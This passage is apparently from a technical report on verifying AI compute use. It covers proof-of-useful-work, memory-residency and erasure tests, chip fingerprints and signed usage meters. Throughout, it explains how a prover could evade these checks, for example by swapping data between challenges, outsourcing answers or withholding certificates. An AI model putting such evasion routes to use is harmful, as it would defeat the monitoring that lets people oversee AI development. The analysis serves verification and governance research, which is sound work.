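With the same A and B as before, suppose E has the rows (1, 1) and (2, 2), and F has the rows (1, 0) and (2, 0). The noisy matrix A + E then has the rows (2, 3) and (5, 6), B + F has the rows (6, 6) and (9, 8), and their product has the rows (39, 36) and (84, 78). With tiles of a single number, the running totals for the top-left entry are 12 and 39. The correction has the rows (20, 14) and (41, 28). Subtracting it from the noisy product gives the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), which is the product the prover wanted.

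Removing completely random noise would take two more full multiplications. A cheater who didn't need AB could skip this step and make three times as many attempts for the same work. The scheme avoids this by using low-rank noise, where E and F are each the product of a tall, thin matrix and a short, wide one. If the tall matrix has 64 columns and n is 32,768, multiplying A by F in two stages takes about 0.4% as much work as a full multiplication.

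Low-rank noise would create a different weakness if the certificate depended only on the final product. A cheat could set A and B to zero and only have to multiply E by F, which is quick because both have low rank. The prover therefore hashes the running totals. Each total depends on the product of two tiles that individually look completely random, even when A and B are zero.

### The assumption behind the scheme

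Each tile is random, but the tiles are not independent, because a few thin matrices generate all of them. Komargodski and colleagues assume, without proof, that nobody can exploit these connections to compute all the running totals much faster than by the known methods. They argue that exploiting the connections would require solving systems of linear equations, which they conjecture is as hard as multiplying the matrices.

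The assumption dates from 2025, so researchers have had much less time to attack it than the repeated-squaring assumption. An earlier attempt at useful work, published in 2017, also gives reason for caution. Its designers later withdrew the claim of usefulness because the honest prover had to solve many instances of a task to prove that it had solved one.

If somebody found a shortcut, a prover could collect certificates for multiplications it had not done. A verifier that counted certificates would overestimate the work.

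### Implementations

Komargodski and Weinstein (2026), in a later paper of the same title, timed cuPoW on five 8-bit integer matrix multiplications from the language models Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek-V3. It took 8% to 34% longer than cuBLAS, NVIDIA's standard library for this arithmetic. The overhead was smallest for the largest multiplication, which took 28.3 milliseconds with cuPoW and 26.2 with cuBLAS. Compared with the routine in vLLM, a popular program for running language models, cuPoW ranged from 32% faster to 22% slower. The theoretical overhead approaches zero as the matrices grow, but at present sizes hashing and handling noise still take a noticeable share of the time.

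The paper leaves floating-point arithmetic as an open problem, which limits the scheme's use for AI because developers mostly train large models with floating-point numbers. It sketches an alternative that rotates the matrices instead of adding noise. The rotations cancel in the final product, so the prover has nothing to remove. This version fails if the prover chooses zero matrices, so it would need an extra safeguard.

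The trade writer Philpot reports that the scheme has been in public use since 27 April 2026, when Pearl Research Labs launched a cryptocurrency based on it. Pearl's miners earn coins by finding certificates. On 14 September the developers published a scheme for 8-bit floating-point numbers, according to a Taiwanese news report, 方 (2026), *Pearl 區塊鏈整合 AI 推論 挖礦獎勵透過 PoUW 模式提供算力*.

### What "useful" means

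In a proof of useful work, the owner of the hardware chooses the matrices. If they come from a language model, the owner gets a matrix product it needs along with the chance of a certificate. But the scheme doesn't require the matrices to be useful. Matrices of zeros or random numbers yield certificates at the same rate, and they have to, because otherwise the owner could gain an advantage by picking easy ones.

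Basu tested this on Pearl. Pearl's verification program checks that the matrix entries are between −64 and 64 and match the commitment, and that the prover multiplied the tile correctly and met the target. It does not check where the matrices came from. Basu's program used random matrices, and a mining pool accepted 44 of its solutions. The most widely used mining software also appeared to generate random matrices, because it contained no text relating to AI models and used less memory than a typical language model would need.

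Basu concludes that the whole network, equivalent to an estimated 320,000 RTX 3090s drawing 112 megawatts, produced no useful AI computation. The evidence does not fully support this, because it comes mainly from one mining program and a pool with about a fifth of the network's capacity, and searching a program for text can miss things. But the economic incentive also supports Basu's conclusion. Basu estimates that running a language model while mining would reduce a miner's solutions by 10% to 30%, so a miner without paying customers is better off using random numbers. In September, 方 also reported that most of the network's computing power was still not serving paid AI work.

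A statistical check on the matrices would be easy to evade. Basu found that uniformly random entries differ clearly from a typical model's weights, which cluster around zero. But a miner can draw random numbers that cluster the same way with almost no extra computation.

The verifier also sees very little of what the prover multiplied. In the basic scheme, a certificate includes A and B, but the prover sends one only after a winning attempt, so the verifier receives nothing from the many losing attempts. A prover that wants to keep the winning matrices private too can use a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that the certificate is valid and reveals nothing else.

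Certificates could still measure total matrix work. Suppose the example cluster trained with a floating-point version of cuPoW, and the verifier set the target so that one certificate appeared for every 10²¹ FLOP on average. The run's 3.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP would yield about 31,000 certificates, enough to estimate the total to within about 1% if the assumption about shortcuts holds.

However, the estimate would be a minimum. A prover could understate its computation by withholding some certificates or by doing part of its training with ordinary multiplication, which produces none. The meter is therefore better suited to showing that a cloud provider delivered the computation a customer paid for than to showing that a state stayed under an agreed limit.

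## Memory tests that look for hidden work

A certificate of useful work cannot show that a chip did nothing else. Some proposals address this by controlling what is in the chip's memory. To run a large model at a useful speed, a GPU has to keep the model's weights (the numbers learned in training) in high-bandwidth memory. If the verifier fills that memory with its own data and can confirm that the data stays there, the memory has no room for a hidden model's weights.

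### How a memory-residency test works

The verifier loads random data into the chip and asks about it later, at moments the prover cannot predict. The prover cannot free the space by compressing the data, because random data does not compress. It could move the data to another device, or delete it and recalculate it when asked. A time limit on answers defeats both methods if fetching or recalculating the data takes measurably longer than reading it from the chip's own memory.

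A few random questions can reveal a large gap. If a prover overwrites 14 of 80 gigabytes, each randomly chosen location has a 17.5% chance of being in the missing part, so 24 questions have a 99% chance of hitting it at least once. Detecting a single missing gigabyte with the same confidence takes about 370 questions.

Monfared and colleagues have the GPU hash the stored data instead of returning pieces of it:

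1. **Loading.** The verifier places a large block of random data in the GPU's memory.
2. **Waiting.** It waits for a random time, up to two minutes in the experiments.
3. **Challenge.** It sends fresh random values. The GPU goes through the stored data once, mixing them in, and then runs many copies of Argon2id, the hash function from the hash puzzles. Each copy reads from places that depend on its earlier results.
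4. **Answer.** The GPU returns one combined hash, and the verifier checks both the hash and the time it took.

The fresh values prevent the prover from preparing answers and then deleting the data. To check a hash, the verifier needs the same data. It also has to give each GPU a different block, or one GPU could answer for all the others. At 60 gigabytes per GPU, the verifier would have to store or regenerate 600 terabytes for the example cluster's 10,000 H100s.

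### Results on an H100

Monfared and colleagues tested this on an H100 with 60 gigabytes of challenge data and took 550 measurements. Response times differed by more than 350 milliseconds between data in the GPU's own memory and data in the host's memory, which the GPU had to read over PCIe. The researchers could still distinguish the two cases when they ran the test remotely, and when the GPU had recently read the data, which shortens the response time.

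The researchers then ran language models of several sizes on the same GPU. The largest, Qwen2.5-72B, did not fit beside the challenge data, even though its weights take only about 36 gigabytes at 4 bits each. Part of the challenge data spilled into host memory, and the answers to the challenge came noticeably later than with smaller models. An operator could avoid this delay by keeping the challenge data in GPU memory, but the model would then run much more slowly.

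Unlike the continuous puzzles, the test barely affected power draw or the speed of a legitimate model that fit in the remaining memory, because the GPU had to respond only occasionally.

The 350-millisecond gap applies when all the data has moved to host memory. If the delay shrinks in proportion to the amount moved, a prover that moved 3 of the 60 gigabytes would answer only about 18 milliseconds late. A verifier measuring over a network could easily miss that.

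The challenge schedule also leaves time for hidden work. Monfared and colleagues drew each waiting time evenly from 0 to 120 seconds, so just after a challenge the chance of another within ten seconds is only 8%. A prover could use those ten seconds for a hidden job and then restore the data from a copy in host memory, which takes about a second over a fast PCIe link. A prover that tried this ten times would probably be late at least once. If the waiting times instead followed an exponential distribution with the same one-minute average, the chance of a challenge within ten seconds would be 15% at every moment. Monfared and colleagues report no practical advantage from such alternatives, but they did not test a prover that swaps data in and out between challenges.

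### What fits in the free memory

On an H100 with 80 gigabytes of memory, the test leaves 20 gigabytes free. A model with 7 billion parameters, stored at 16 bits (2 bytes) each, needs:

7 billion × 2 bytes = 14 gigabytes

That leaves the model 6 gigabytes for working data, so it could run without displacing any of the challenge data. At 4 bits per parameter, a model with 32 billion parameters would take up 16 gigabytes and might also fit.

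Training a model takes more memory than running it. A common training method needs about 16 bytes per parameter, so the 20 gigabytes free on each chip would be enough to train a model of only about 1.25 billion parameters. But a hidden job can be spread over many chips, and the free memory in the example cluster adds up to 200 terabytes. Training a model with a trillion parameters would take 16 terabytes, the free memory of 800 chips. The job would also need space for intermediate results and would run less efficiently than on empty chips, but the test would not rule it out.

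The test also gives little information about how hard the chip is working. Between challenges, a program that fits in the free memory can use every tensor core without the memory test detecting it. A work puzzle might detect such a program.

### Telling local memory from a neighbour's

Host memory is only one place to hide the data. In a data centre, thousands of other servers are connected by very fast links, some of which let one machine read another's memory directly. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives typical times for reading a small piece of data:

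| Where the data is | Time to read it |
|---|---|
| Main memory of the server being tested | 70 to 200 nanoseconds |
| Main memory of another server | 1,000 to 2,000 nanoseconds |
| A very fast solid-state disk | 3,000 to 6,000 nanoseconds |

Using another server's memory adds a microsecond or two, about ten times the timing noise on a carefully tuned connection, so a verifier should in principle be able to detect it. But the timer would have to sit at the server's network connection, because every switch between them adds noise. Cankaya knows of no demonstration that a timer anywhere on a network can distinguish one server's memory from another's. If a timer cannot, the verifier has to fill all the servers' memory together, as if it were one large memory, or physically disconnect the servers.

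Software attestation, an older area of research, also needs a nearby timer. It uses timed calculations to check a device that contains no trusted hardware. One method for mobile phones, memory-printing, fills the phone's free working memory with pseudorandom data. Any malicious program then has to use slower flash storage, and the delay reveals it. The method's designers preferred to put the timer on the SIM card because delays on the mobile network varied too much.

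SAGE, which Ivanov and colleagues presented in 2023, brought software attestation to GPUs. As Cankaya describes it, a checksum program occupies all the GPU's processors and their registers (small, fast stores beside the arithmetic units), forcing other data into high-bandwidth memory. A program in an Intel SGX enclave, a trusted execution environment on the same server, times the checksum over PCIe. The timing is precise, but a rival government would have little reason to trust an enclave on a server that the prover owns.

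### Proving that a chip stayed idle

A memory-exhaustion protocol aims to use the memory test to formally guarantee that the prover computed nothing beyond an agreed task. At the end of an agreed period, the verifier decides whether to report the prover for a breach. An ideal protocol would catch a forbidden computation at least 99% of the time and never report an honest prover. Apart from a fixed start-up overhead, it would at most double the time and memory the agreed task needs.

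The simplest agreed task is to do nothing. Suppose the prover has one computer with no disk and no connection to other machines. At the start, the verifier sends enough random bits to fill 99% of its memory. At the end, the verifier asks for the bits back and checks that they are unchanged. On an 80-gigabyte GPU, the prover would have only 0.8 gigabytes to work with in between.

The prover can still borrow the filled memory if it restores every bit in time, for example by adding a number to a stored value and subtracting it later. Complexity theorists call this catalytic computation because the memory, like a chemical catalyst, ends up as it began. The borrowed space is probably of little practical use, but the argument that it adds little power rests on unproved assumptions about the difficulty of certain computations. The protocol therefore rules out any computation that cannot run in 1%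 of the memory, even with the help of the borrowed space.

Sending that much data is slow. At 0.1 gigabytes a second, filling one GPU would take about 13 minutes, and reading the data back would take another 13. A second version of the protocol sends only short messages:

1. **Fill.** The verifier sends a 100-bit seed. The prover expands it with a deliberately slow function into a string that fills 99% of its memory.
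2. **Question.** The verifier sends a new 100-bit value. The prover expands it with a fast hash function into a second string of the same length, which it can produce piece by piece without storing it.
3. **Answer.** The prover multiplies the two strings bit by bit, adds up the results, and replies 0 if the total is even or 1 if it is odd.
4. **Repeat.** The verifier reports the prover if an answer is wrong or takes more than twice as long as an honest one. Otherwise it sends the next question straight away.

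If the stored string is 1011 and the second string is 1101, the products are 1, 0, 0 and 1. They add up to 2, so the answer is 0. Each answer depends on about half of the stored bits, spread throughout the memory. A prover that has deleted a sizeable part of the string cannot recalculate that part in time, so it has to guess the answer. It has a one in two chance of guessing one answer correctly, and about a one in a million chance of guessing twenty.

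Real servers have disks and ordinary processors, and the prover could use either to cheat. It could keep part of the string on a disk and fetch it for each question. At 10 gigabytes a second, every tenth of a second of slack in the time limit lets the prover fetch another gigabyte. It could also have the server's main processor calculate part of the answer from a copy in that processor's memory. Multiplying bits is easy for an ordinary processor, so a question based on matrix multiplication, which strongly favours the GPU, might work better. It is an open question whether any version would work on an H100.

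To prove that it is idle under the timed protocol, a chip must respond to challenges continuously, which uses power and wears the hardware. If an agreement only requires chips to be off, it is easier for inspectors to check instead that the data centre is using little power and cooling.

Power measurements are less conclusive when the chips are doing permitted work. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) analyses a verifier with a trusted meter outside the chip. It assumes that the declared computation ran, because the meter alone cannot confirm this. That assumption is not needed for a chip declared idle, which has no declared computation.

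### Allowing one computation and nothing else

A more ambitious protocol would let the prover run one approved program, such as a particular language model, while leaving the prover no memory for anything else. It would do this by filling the memory with the approved program's own data, in a form that the prover cannot read or compress.

The verifier chooses a secret scrambling rule, applies it to a blank memory, and sends the result to the prover. It also sends a program that unscrambles a small part of the memory, carries out one step of the approved computation, and scrambles the result. The verifier obfuscates this program, rewriting it so that it still works but reveals nothing about how. The prover runs the program repeatedly. To the prover, the memory looks like random data throughout, and overwriting any of it would ruin the computation. At the end, the prover returns the whole memory,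 and the verifier unscrambles it and checks the result, perhaps using a short proof of correctness.

Nobody has rigorously shown that this sketch is secure. Perfect obfuscation is impossible for programs in general. A weaker kind, indistinguishability obfuscation, may be enough, but in practice it would slow the computation by far more than the factor of two that the ideal allows. The prover also cannot read the model's answers until the verifier unscrambles them, which would make serving customers very hard.

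Even the right goal is unclear, because a strict definition would forbid the prover from looking at the model's intermediate results, although that seems harmless. The approach may also be unnecessary. If two rival states want to run a known model and nothing else, they could put the chips in a data centre on neutral ground and have a technician from each side help set up every server. The protocols would be worthwhile only if a treaty had to cover chips that their owners insisted on running themselves.

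### Wiping memory between jobs

A verifier could fill the memory from time to time and then release it, instead of keeping it full. Filling the memory erases whatever was there, including any hidden model. Researchers call this a proof of secure erasure. According to *Empirical Evaluation of Memory-Erasure Protocols* (2025), Perito and Tsudik introduced the first software-based protocol in 2010.

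Until 2019, all such protocols assumed that the device could communicate only with the verifier during the wipe, since a helper could otherwise store the data or calculate the answers for it. Later protocols use distance bounding, in which the verifier sets a time limit for each reply that is too short for a distant helper to contribute. *Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements* (Bursuc et al., 2024) proves that three protocols of this kind are secure even if the device communicates with an outside attacker.

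*Memory Wipes*, by the engineering company Amodo Design, adapts their approach to AI servers. The verifier sends a short seed, and the server uses it to calculate a different 32-byte label for each memory location. Each label is the hash of the location's number and several earlier labels. The verifier then asks for labels at random locations and checks them against answers it has already calculated. Sending random data instead of a seed would take two to three hours for a rack with 500 terabytes of memory and disks, over a 400-gigabit-per-second link.

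The server must not be able to delete a label and recalculate it when asked. Some labels take only a few hashes to reproduce, so the server calculates them, uses them to make others, and then discards them, keeping only the labels that are hard to reproduce. To fill 130 gibibytes as a single block, the server would have to calculate 9.1 trillion labels to get 4.4 billion usable ones. This would take about 61 hours at the 40.9 million hashes a second that Amodo Design measured on a 32-core processor.

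The time limit shows how hard each label has to be. If the verifier allows one millisecond for a reply, the processor can do at most:

40.9 million hashes per second × 0.001 seconds = 40,900 hashes

The method needs a power of two, so Amodo Design required every stored label to take at least 65,536 hashes to reproduce. Much smaller blocks can meet this requirement, and they need far fewer discarded labels and can be filled in parallel. Using different hash functions on the GPU and the main processor also made it harder for either to help the other cheat. From measurements on a server with H200 GPUs, the company estimates that wiping the working memory of one GB200 server, a newer and larger model, would take about 43 minutes. Cankaya similarly expects tens of minutes for a pod of a few hundred accelerators, with all of them filling their memory at once.

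A limit of one millisecond does not stop the server from fetching a label from elsewhere. By Cankaya's figures, a nearby server could supply it in one or two microseconds. Light in an optical fibre can travel about 100 kilometres and back in a millisecond. Amodo Design deliberately overestimated the network delay when it chose the limit, and says that all the memory in the system must be wiped at the same time so that nobody can move data from one part to another. Machines outside the wiped group would still have to be disconnected or too slow to help.

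A shorter limit would make cheating harder and the wipe faster. With a ten-microsecond limit, the processor could do only 409 hashes in time, so each label would need to take only 512 hashes to reproduce. This would allow even smaller blocks.

### Disks and leftover memory

Disks take much longer to wipe. Amodo Design tested a one-terabyte drive with an advertised write speed of 4,000 megabytes a second. The drive sustained that speed for only about 12 gibibytes, because such drives have a small fast section and are much slower beyond it. It averaged 160 mebibytes a second and took about an hour and 35 minutes to fill. At that rate, filling the 15 terabytes of disk in a GB200 system would take around 24 hours. Writing to several drives at once might help, and a data centre could avoid most of the problem by keeping its disks outside the servers that need wiping.

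The wipe has to leave some memory intact to hold the program that performs it. On a Raspberry Pi, a small hobbyist computer, Amodo Design wiped more than 1,900 of 2,000 megabytes of working memory. Operating systems normally keep programs from accessing physical memory directly, so the engineers had to build the wiping program into the core of a stripped-down Linux system, where mistakes crashed the machine. They think a minimal system could leave less than one gibibyte unwiped, though adding GPU drivers will make this harder. The trial did not cover the memory in network switches and other devices.

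The amount of memory that can be left unwiped depends on the smallest model worth hiding. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* considers a rack of 100 GPUs with 192 gigabytes each. A one-gigabyte model would take up about 0.005% of the rack's memory, so the wipe would have to cover more than 99.99%. About 57,500 random questions would give a 95% chance of detecting an unwiped gigabyte, and at one millisecond each they would take less than a minute. Wiping the memory this thoroughly is harder than checking it, because one gibibyte left on each server would put the rack over the limit.

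### Useful work or a full chip

Memory-residency tests suit chips that should be idle better than chips at work, because a test that fills a chip's memory also prevents legitimate use. The 60-gigabyte residency test leaves 20 gigabytes free and does not show whether an honest operator or a cheat is using them. Raising the fill to 79 gigabytes would exclude most hidden models, but also nearly every model the owner might want to run.

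Periodic wipes trade time for memory, and how often they are needed depends on what the prover might be doing. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* focuses on reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by attempting tasks and learning from the results. A developer could secretly generate the attempts on chips declared for serving customers and do the rest of the training in a hidden data centre. It would have to keep sending updated versions of the model to the declared chips. If the verifier limited each rack's connection to 100 kilobytes a second, a three-gigabyte update would take more than eight hours, and a wipe during the transfer would erase it.

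A 43-minute wipe would take up 9% of a server's time if done every eight hours and 72% if done every hour, not counting the time to reload the approved model. The essay calls for wipes every few minutes, because a developer might learn to split its model into much smaller pieces, and a 5-megabyte piece could arrive within a minute. Current methods are far too slow for this. Wiping would also be awkward for declared training, because the model changes constantly, so the verifier could not simply restore it from a list of approved versions.

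Cankaya lists a forthcoming paper on "computational accounting", in which the verifier would send enough data to fill all of a system's memory and caches, then ask for random parts of it under a deadline. As with other wipes, the owner would have to stop work on the system while the memory was full.

The remaining option is to count the legitimate workload as part of the fill. A prover that says its chips hold a certain model could answer timed questions about the model's weights, just as it would about random data. But a running model also needs memory for its customers' conversations, and the amount changes from moment to moment. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* proposes rerunning a sample of the declared requests, measuring how much memory they need, and comparing the total with what the servers have. The essay sets a target of accounting for more than 95% of the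 memory or computation, because a state might be able to hide about 5% of its chips in secret data centres anyway. Its author knew of no prototype that reached this level, but later added that the method was probably workable. The method would require trustworthy records of each server's inputs and outputs, and a way to replay them.

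## Tying a proof to a particular chip

A correct answer to a delay function or a work puzzle looks the same whichever machine produced it, so a verifier needs more than correct answers as evidence about the 10,000 H100s on the prover's list.

### Identity blindness

Yesmukhanov and Tlessova prove a short result about this, which they call identity blindness. It covers any publicly verifiable proof that contains nothing only a named party could have produced. A VDF's input, number of steps, output and proof fit this description because they involve none of the prover's secrets.

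Suppose that two producers, P₀ and P₁, make valid proofs that follow the same probability distribution. A verifier receives one proof, τ, and uses some procedure A to guess who made it. The lemma states that:

Pr[A names P₀, if P₀ made τ] = Pr[A names P₀, if P₁ made τ]

The procedure's only input is τ, which has the same distribution in both cases, so its output does too. If it outputs P₀ 70% of the time when P₀ did the work, it also outputs P₀ 70% of the time when P₁ did. When both producers are equally likely, it is therefore right half the time.

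With a VDF such as Wesolowski's, a laptop and an H100 that follow the same procedure produce the same output and proof. Solutions to hash puzzles vary from run to run, but another machine that searches the same way produces the same pattern of solutions.

The prover can therefore relay challenges to other machines or buy the answers. Twenty matrix puzzles a week take an H100 about 24 minutes. If the verifier spreads these tests evenly over the week, only about 24 of the example cluster's 10,000 chips are working on them at any moment, and a rented pool of slightly more than 24 chips could produce the whole cluster's answers. Testing every chip at once would force the prover to find 10,000 H100s for those 24 minutes, but these could be different chips from the ones on its list.

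The lemma does not apply if the verifier has information that differs between machines, such as how long the answer takes to arrive, small errors in a machine's arithmetic, or the use of a secret that only one machine holds.

### Response times

A time limit on answers is much better at ruling out slow machines than distant ones. Suppose a chip needs ten seconds to compute a VDF. A machine that is 1% faster finishes a tenth of a second sooner, which is enough time for a signal to travel about 10,000 kilometres through optical fibre and back. A slightly faster machine on another continent could therefore answer as quickly as the chip under test.

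Timing gives better evidence of distance when the task takes almost no time. O'Gara and colleagues describe a location check in which servers at known places, called landmarks, each send the chip a challenge. The chip signs the challenge with its private key, and the landmark times the reply. Since nothing travels faster than light, a reply that arrives within ten milliseconds must have come from less than 1,500 kilometres away. Several landmarks can narrow the location further, though indirect routes and congestion slow the replies and make the estimates less precise.

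Ansari rates the software version of this check as feasible in the near term, and cites an estimate of under $1 million to set up and run several dozen landmarks over several years. However, the check locates whatever device holds the key, so if the owner can copy the key out of the chip, the chip could be anywhere. The check also doesn't show what the chip was computing.

### Rounding errors as a fingerprint

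Monfared and colleagues try to identify the kind of GPU from its rounding errors. As in the matrix puzzles, the order in which numbers are added can change the rounded result. If each result is rounded to three significant digits, adding 1,000 + 4 + 4 from left to right gives 1,000, because each 4 is rounded away. Adding the two 4s first gives 1,008, which rounds to 1,010.

GPU models differ in the order in which they add the terms of a matrix product, partly because NVIDIA's software libraries choose different routines for different chips. They also differ in when they round. Some operations multiply and add with a single rounding at the end, while others round after each step. Earlier studies found that the resulting errors are stable for each GPU model and differ between models.

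Monfared and colleagues combine these errors with their memory test:

1. **Calculation.** The GPU runs a fixed series of neural-network layers on a fixed input. It repeats this with the data grouped into batches of different shapes, which makes the library use different routines.
2. **Fingerprint.** It collects the small differences between the results in a list and hashes the list to get a short identifier.
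3. **Masking.** It uses the identifier as a key to generate a mask for each block of the verifier's data in its memory, and combines each block with its mask.
4. **Answer.** It computes the memory test's hash from the masked data.

A different GPU model would get a different identifier, and therefore different masks and a wrong answer, which makes it harder to pass the test with cheaper chips. But two H100s have the same identifier, so a rented H100 passes as easily as one on the prover's list. The researchers consider outsourcing to the same model acceptable.

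The paper also acknowledges that the method is "not a secure binding". The calculation and its input are fixed, so the prover could produce the identifier once on an H100 and copy it to any other device. Changing the input for each test would prevent this, but the prover could still keep one H100 to calculate identifiers and have other machines do the rest of the work. The verifier would also have to specify the software version, since an update to the library could change an honest chip's identifier.

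Distinguishing two chips of the same model takes a different kind of fingerprint. A physically unclonable function is a circuit that turns tiny, accidental manufacturing differences into a secret value unique to each chip, which designers usually use to generate a cryptographic key. Ansari lists this as a possible way to identify AI chips, but notes that its security and feasibility need more research.

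### Keys inside the chip

A digital signature uses a pair of keys. The private key produces signatures, and anyone with the public key can check them but cannot produce new ones. NVIDIA fuses keys into each H100 during manufacture. At startup, the chip runs only firmware with a valid signature, and it can then sign an attestation.

The verifier must also know which public keys belong to real chips. If the manufacturer secretly added a key to the list and gave the prover the matching private key, the prover could use a program on an ordinary server to impersonate an H100. For chips that several countries rely on, *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) suggests that every party that monitors the manufacturing should publish its own list of keys, so that outsiders can compare the lists.

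A chip's signature on a VDF proof does not show that the chip did the squarings, because another processor could do them and pass the result to the chip, which can sign it in an instant. Ruling this out would require protected firmware that signs a result only if the chip's own cores computed it. But a verifier that trusts the firmware to do this could also trust it to count the chip's ordinary work, and counting would take much less of the chip's time than computing a VDF.

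### Intel's proof of elapsed time

The participants in a blockchain have to agree on who adds the next block of records. Bitcoin settles this with work puzzles, which use a great deal of electricity. A method called "proof of elapsed time" uses trusted hardware instead. According to Bowman, Das and colleagues (2021), in *On Elapsed Time Consensus Protocols*, Intel engineers developed the method and contributed it to the blockchain platform Hyperledger Sawtooth.

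In Intel's design, each participant has an enclave, a type of trusted execution environment. The enclave picks a random waiting time, and the participant whose wait ends first adds the block. *Blockchain Technology Overview* (2019) explains that participants are idle while they wait, and can then ask the enclave for a signed certificate that they waited the assigned time.

The "proof" is a signed statement that a waiting period has passed. It is not evidence of computation, because the design was meant to avoid computation. Unlike a VDF proof, it is only as reliable as the enclave's clock and key.

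*Consensus in the Age of Blockchains* (2017) points out that an attacker who breaks a single enclave can win every round. *Hyperledger Sawtooth Blockchain Security (Part One)* (Anderson, 2018) describes several safeguards that Sawtooth's developers added. A statistical test checks whether a participant wins too often. New participants must wait for a set number of blocks before they can add their own, and all participants can add only a limited number of blocks before renewing their certification. A version of Sawtooth that simulates the enclave in ordinary software can cope with participants that crash but not with ones that cheat.

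Bowman and colleagues later proved that a simplified version of the protocol is secure if most participants are honest. With an improved test for winning too often and a slightly stronger honest-majority assumption, it did not need enclaves. This result does not help a verifier facing a single AI company or state, because there is no honest majority.

A related blockchain scheme, Resource-Efficient Mining, is closer to a usage meter. Participants run useful programs in their enclaves, which count the instructions executed, and each instruction acts as a lottery ticket for adding the next block. The enclave signs a statement that the useful work took place and that the program increased the counter correctly. The scheme has the same weakness, because someone who breaks one enclave can fake any number of tickets.

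### Signed usage meters

O'Gara and colleagues propose a similar approach for AI chips. The chip generates its own pair of keys, ideally in a dedicated security module, and the chip's owner gives the public key to the verifier before any measurements begin. A meter counts clock cycles or some other sign of activity. The chip then signs the readings with the private key, which never leaves the chip.

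The claim a reading supports depends on what is counted. Counting clock cycles measures roughly how long the chip was switched on, because its clock runs even when the chip is idle, while counting arithmetic operations measures how much work it did. O'Gara and colleagues leave open which measures would be the most accurate and hardest to manipulate.

In the example cluster, each H100 performs about 1.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP an hour. If every chip signed one reading an hour for 90 days, the verifier would receive 21.6 million readings. At 200 bytes each, they would take up about 4.3 gigabytes, and the chips would spend almost no time producing them. Each reading should give the total operations the chip has performed since it was made, so that if a prover withheld the reading for a busy hour, the next one would still include that hour's operations. With a proof of useful work, a prover can hide work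 by withholding the certificates for it.

The verifier also needs to know when the chip took each reading. If the chip is online, including a fresh challenge in each reading prevents the prover from sending an old reading. An offline chip needs a protected clock that keeps running when the power is off. Such a clock would precisely date an entry from day 30 of an offline period, whereas a chain of VDFs, under the tenfold rule, could place it only between day 3 and day 84.

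Ansari's taxonomy of 20 hardware mechanisms for AI governance describes several ways to build a meter. The cheapest is to adapt the counters already in the H100, but these are the easiest for an owner to manipulate. Another design spreads thousands of small security blocks across the chip. Each block starts with an allowance that falls as the chip computes, and the chip stops working properly if the allowance runs out. Ten thousand blocks of 40,000 transistors each would take up about 0.5% of an H100's 80 billion transistors. Disabling all of them is harder because there are so many, but no single protective casing surrounds them.

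The third design puts the metering in a separate processor, which Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) call a guarantee processor in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*. It sits between the AI chip and the outside world, in a sealed enclosure with the chip. If someone tampers with the enclosure, the device erases its signing key, and it can also be set to destroy the chip. The guarantee processor could also run other checks, and its owners or a group of governments could update the rules it applies. Ansari considers this design easier to protect than scattered blocks, but notes that the whole system depends on one processor.

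### Adding up the work of many chips

Applying a limit on the computation used to train one model requires a total for every chip that contributed. Adding up the chips' meter readings would include unrelated jobs, while passing a running total along with the data could count the same work twice. Suppose chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends its results to chip B, which performs another 1,000 and sends its results back. If A adds B's running total of 3,000 to its own 2,000, it gets 5,000, although the two chips performed only 3,000.

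Petrie and Aarne avoid this by keeping a separate count for each chip:

1. Every chip is turned off and on again to clear its memory. Its guarantee processor then creates a new session number and sets its count to zero.
2. Whenever a chip sends data to another, its guarantee processor attaches its full list of session numbers and counts.
3. The receiving processor adds any new sessions to its own list. If a session is on both lists, it keeps the higher count.
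4. When a result leaves the cluster, the guarantee processor signs the list that goes with it.

In the example, A's list would show 2,000 operations for A and 1,000 for B. For the 10,000-chip cluster, the list would be smaller than 300 kilobytes, which is small compared with the data that chips exchange during training.

The method assumes that each guarantee processor has an accurate count for its own chip. Petrie and Aarne suggest that it could read the chip's performance counters, inspect the programs sent to the chip, or estimate the count from power use. Each option could introduce errors or give the owner a way to cheat. Data from outside the cluster could also contain the results of earlier, unmetered training. The guarantee processor would record the amount of outside data and its hash so an auditor could later check where it came from.

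### When meters could be available

Ansari rates on-chip metering as "requires R&D", meaning it is technically plausible but has no working prototype. The taxonomy cites an estimate that leading chip companies would take 18 months to four years to develop it, and that the new chips would take another four years to become widespread enough.

Petrie and Aarne reach a similar figure in a different way. They allow one to four years to add the hardware to all leading chip designs, and another 2.7 to 3.9 years for older chips to stop being useful for training the most advanced models. The total is 3.7 to 7.9 years after manufacturers start serious work. If manufacturers started in December 2026, the change would be complete between 2030 and 2034.

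Adding a device to existing servers would be quicker than redesigning the GPU. Petrie and Aarne favour replacing the network card, which already handles data travelling between servers and can read a GPU's memory directly. Other companies could build the replacement, although they would need data-centre operators to cooperate. But an owner might find it easier to disconnect an added device or feed it false data than to alter a circuit inside the chip.

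Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version of their design is feasible, but expect early versions to compromise on security and on how complex the rules can be. An existing prototype measures a chip's power use, but it is much simpler than the full design, which would also have to check the chip's computations.

### Trust in the maker and the enclosure

A signed reading is good evidence only if the manufacturer did not keep a copy of the key or build in a way to change the count. A government may not be willing to trust a company in a rival country on this. Petrie and Aarne propose publishing the guarantee processor's design so each side can compare it with scans of randomly chosen chips. Another option is to put three processors from different manufacturers in each device and accept a result when at least two agree. This would stop one dishonest manufacturer from falsifying a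 reading if the other two processors worked correctly.

The owner is also a threat, since it may have the chip in its own building for years. Researchers with physical access have broken commercial enclaves. Petrie and Aarne think national governments could probably defeat even the best enclosures available, but they say the cost per device is hard to estimate. AI chips are also harder to enclose than the small security modules banks use, because a single AI chip can give off 1,200 watts of heat and its cooling system has to pass through or around the enclosure.

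If inspectors can visit, Petrie and Aarne consider it enough for a meter's enclosure to be tamper-evident, meaning that opening it leaves traces. An owner might conceal damage to a few devices, but would find it much harder to hide it across a large share of a data centre.

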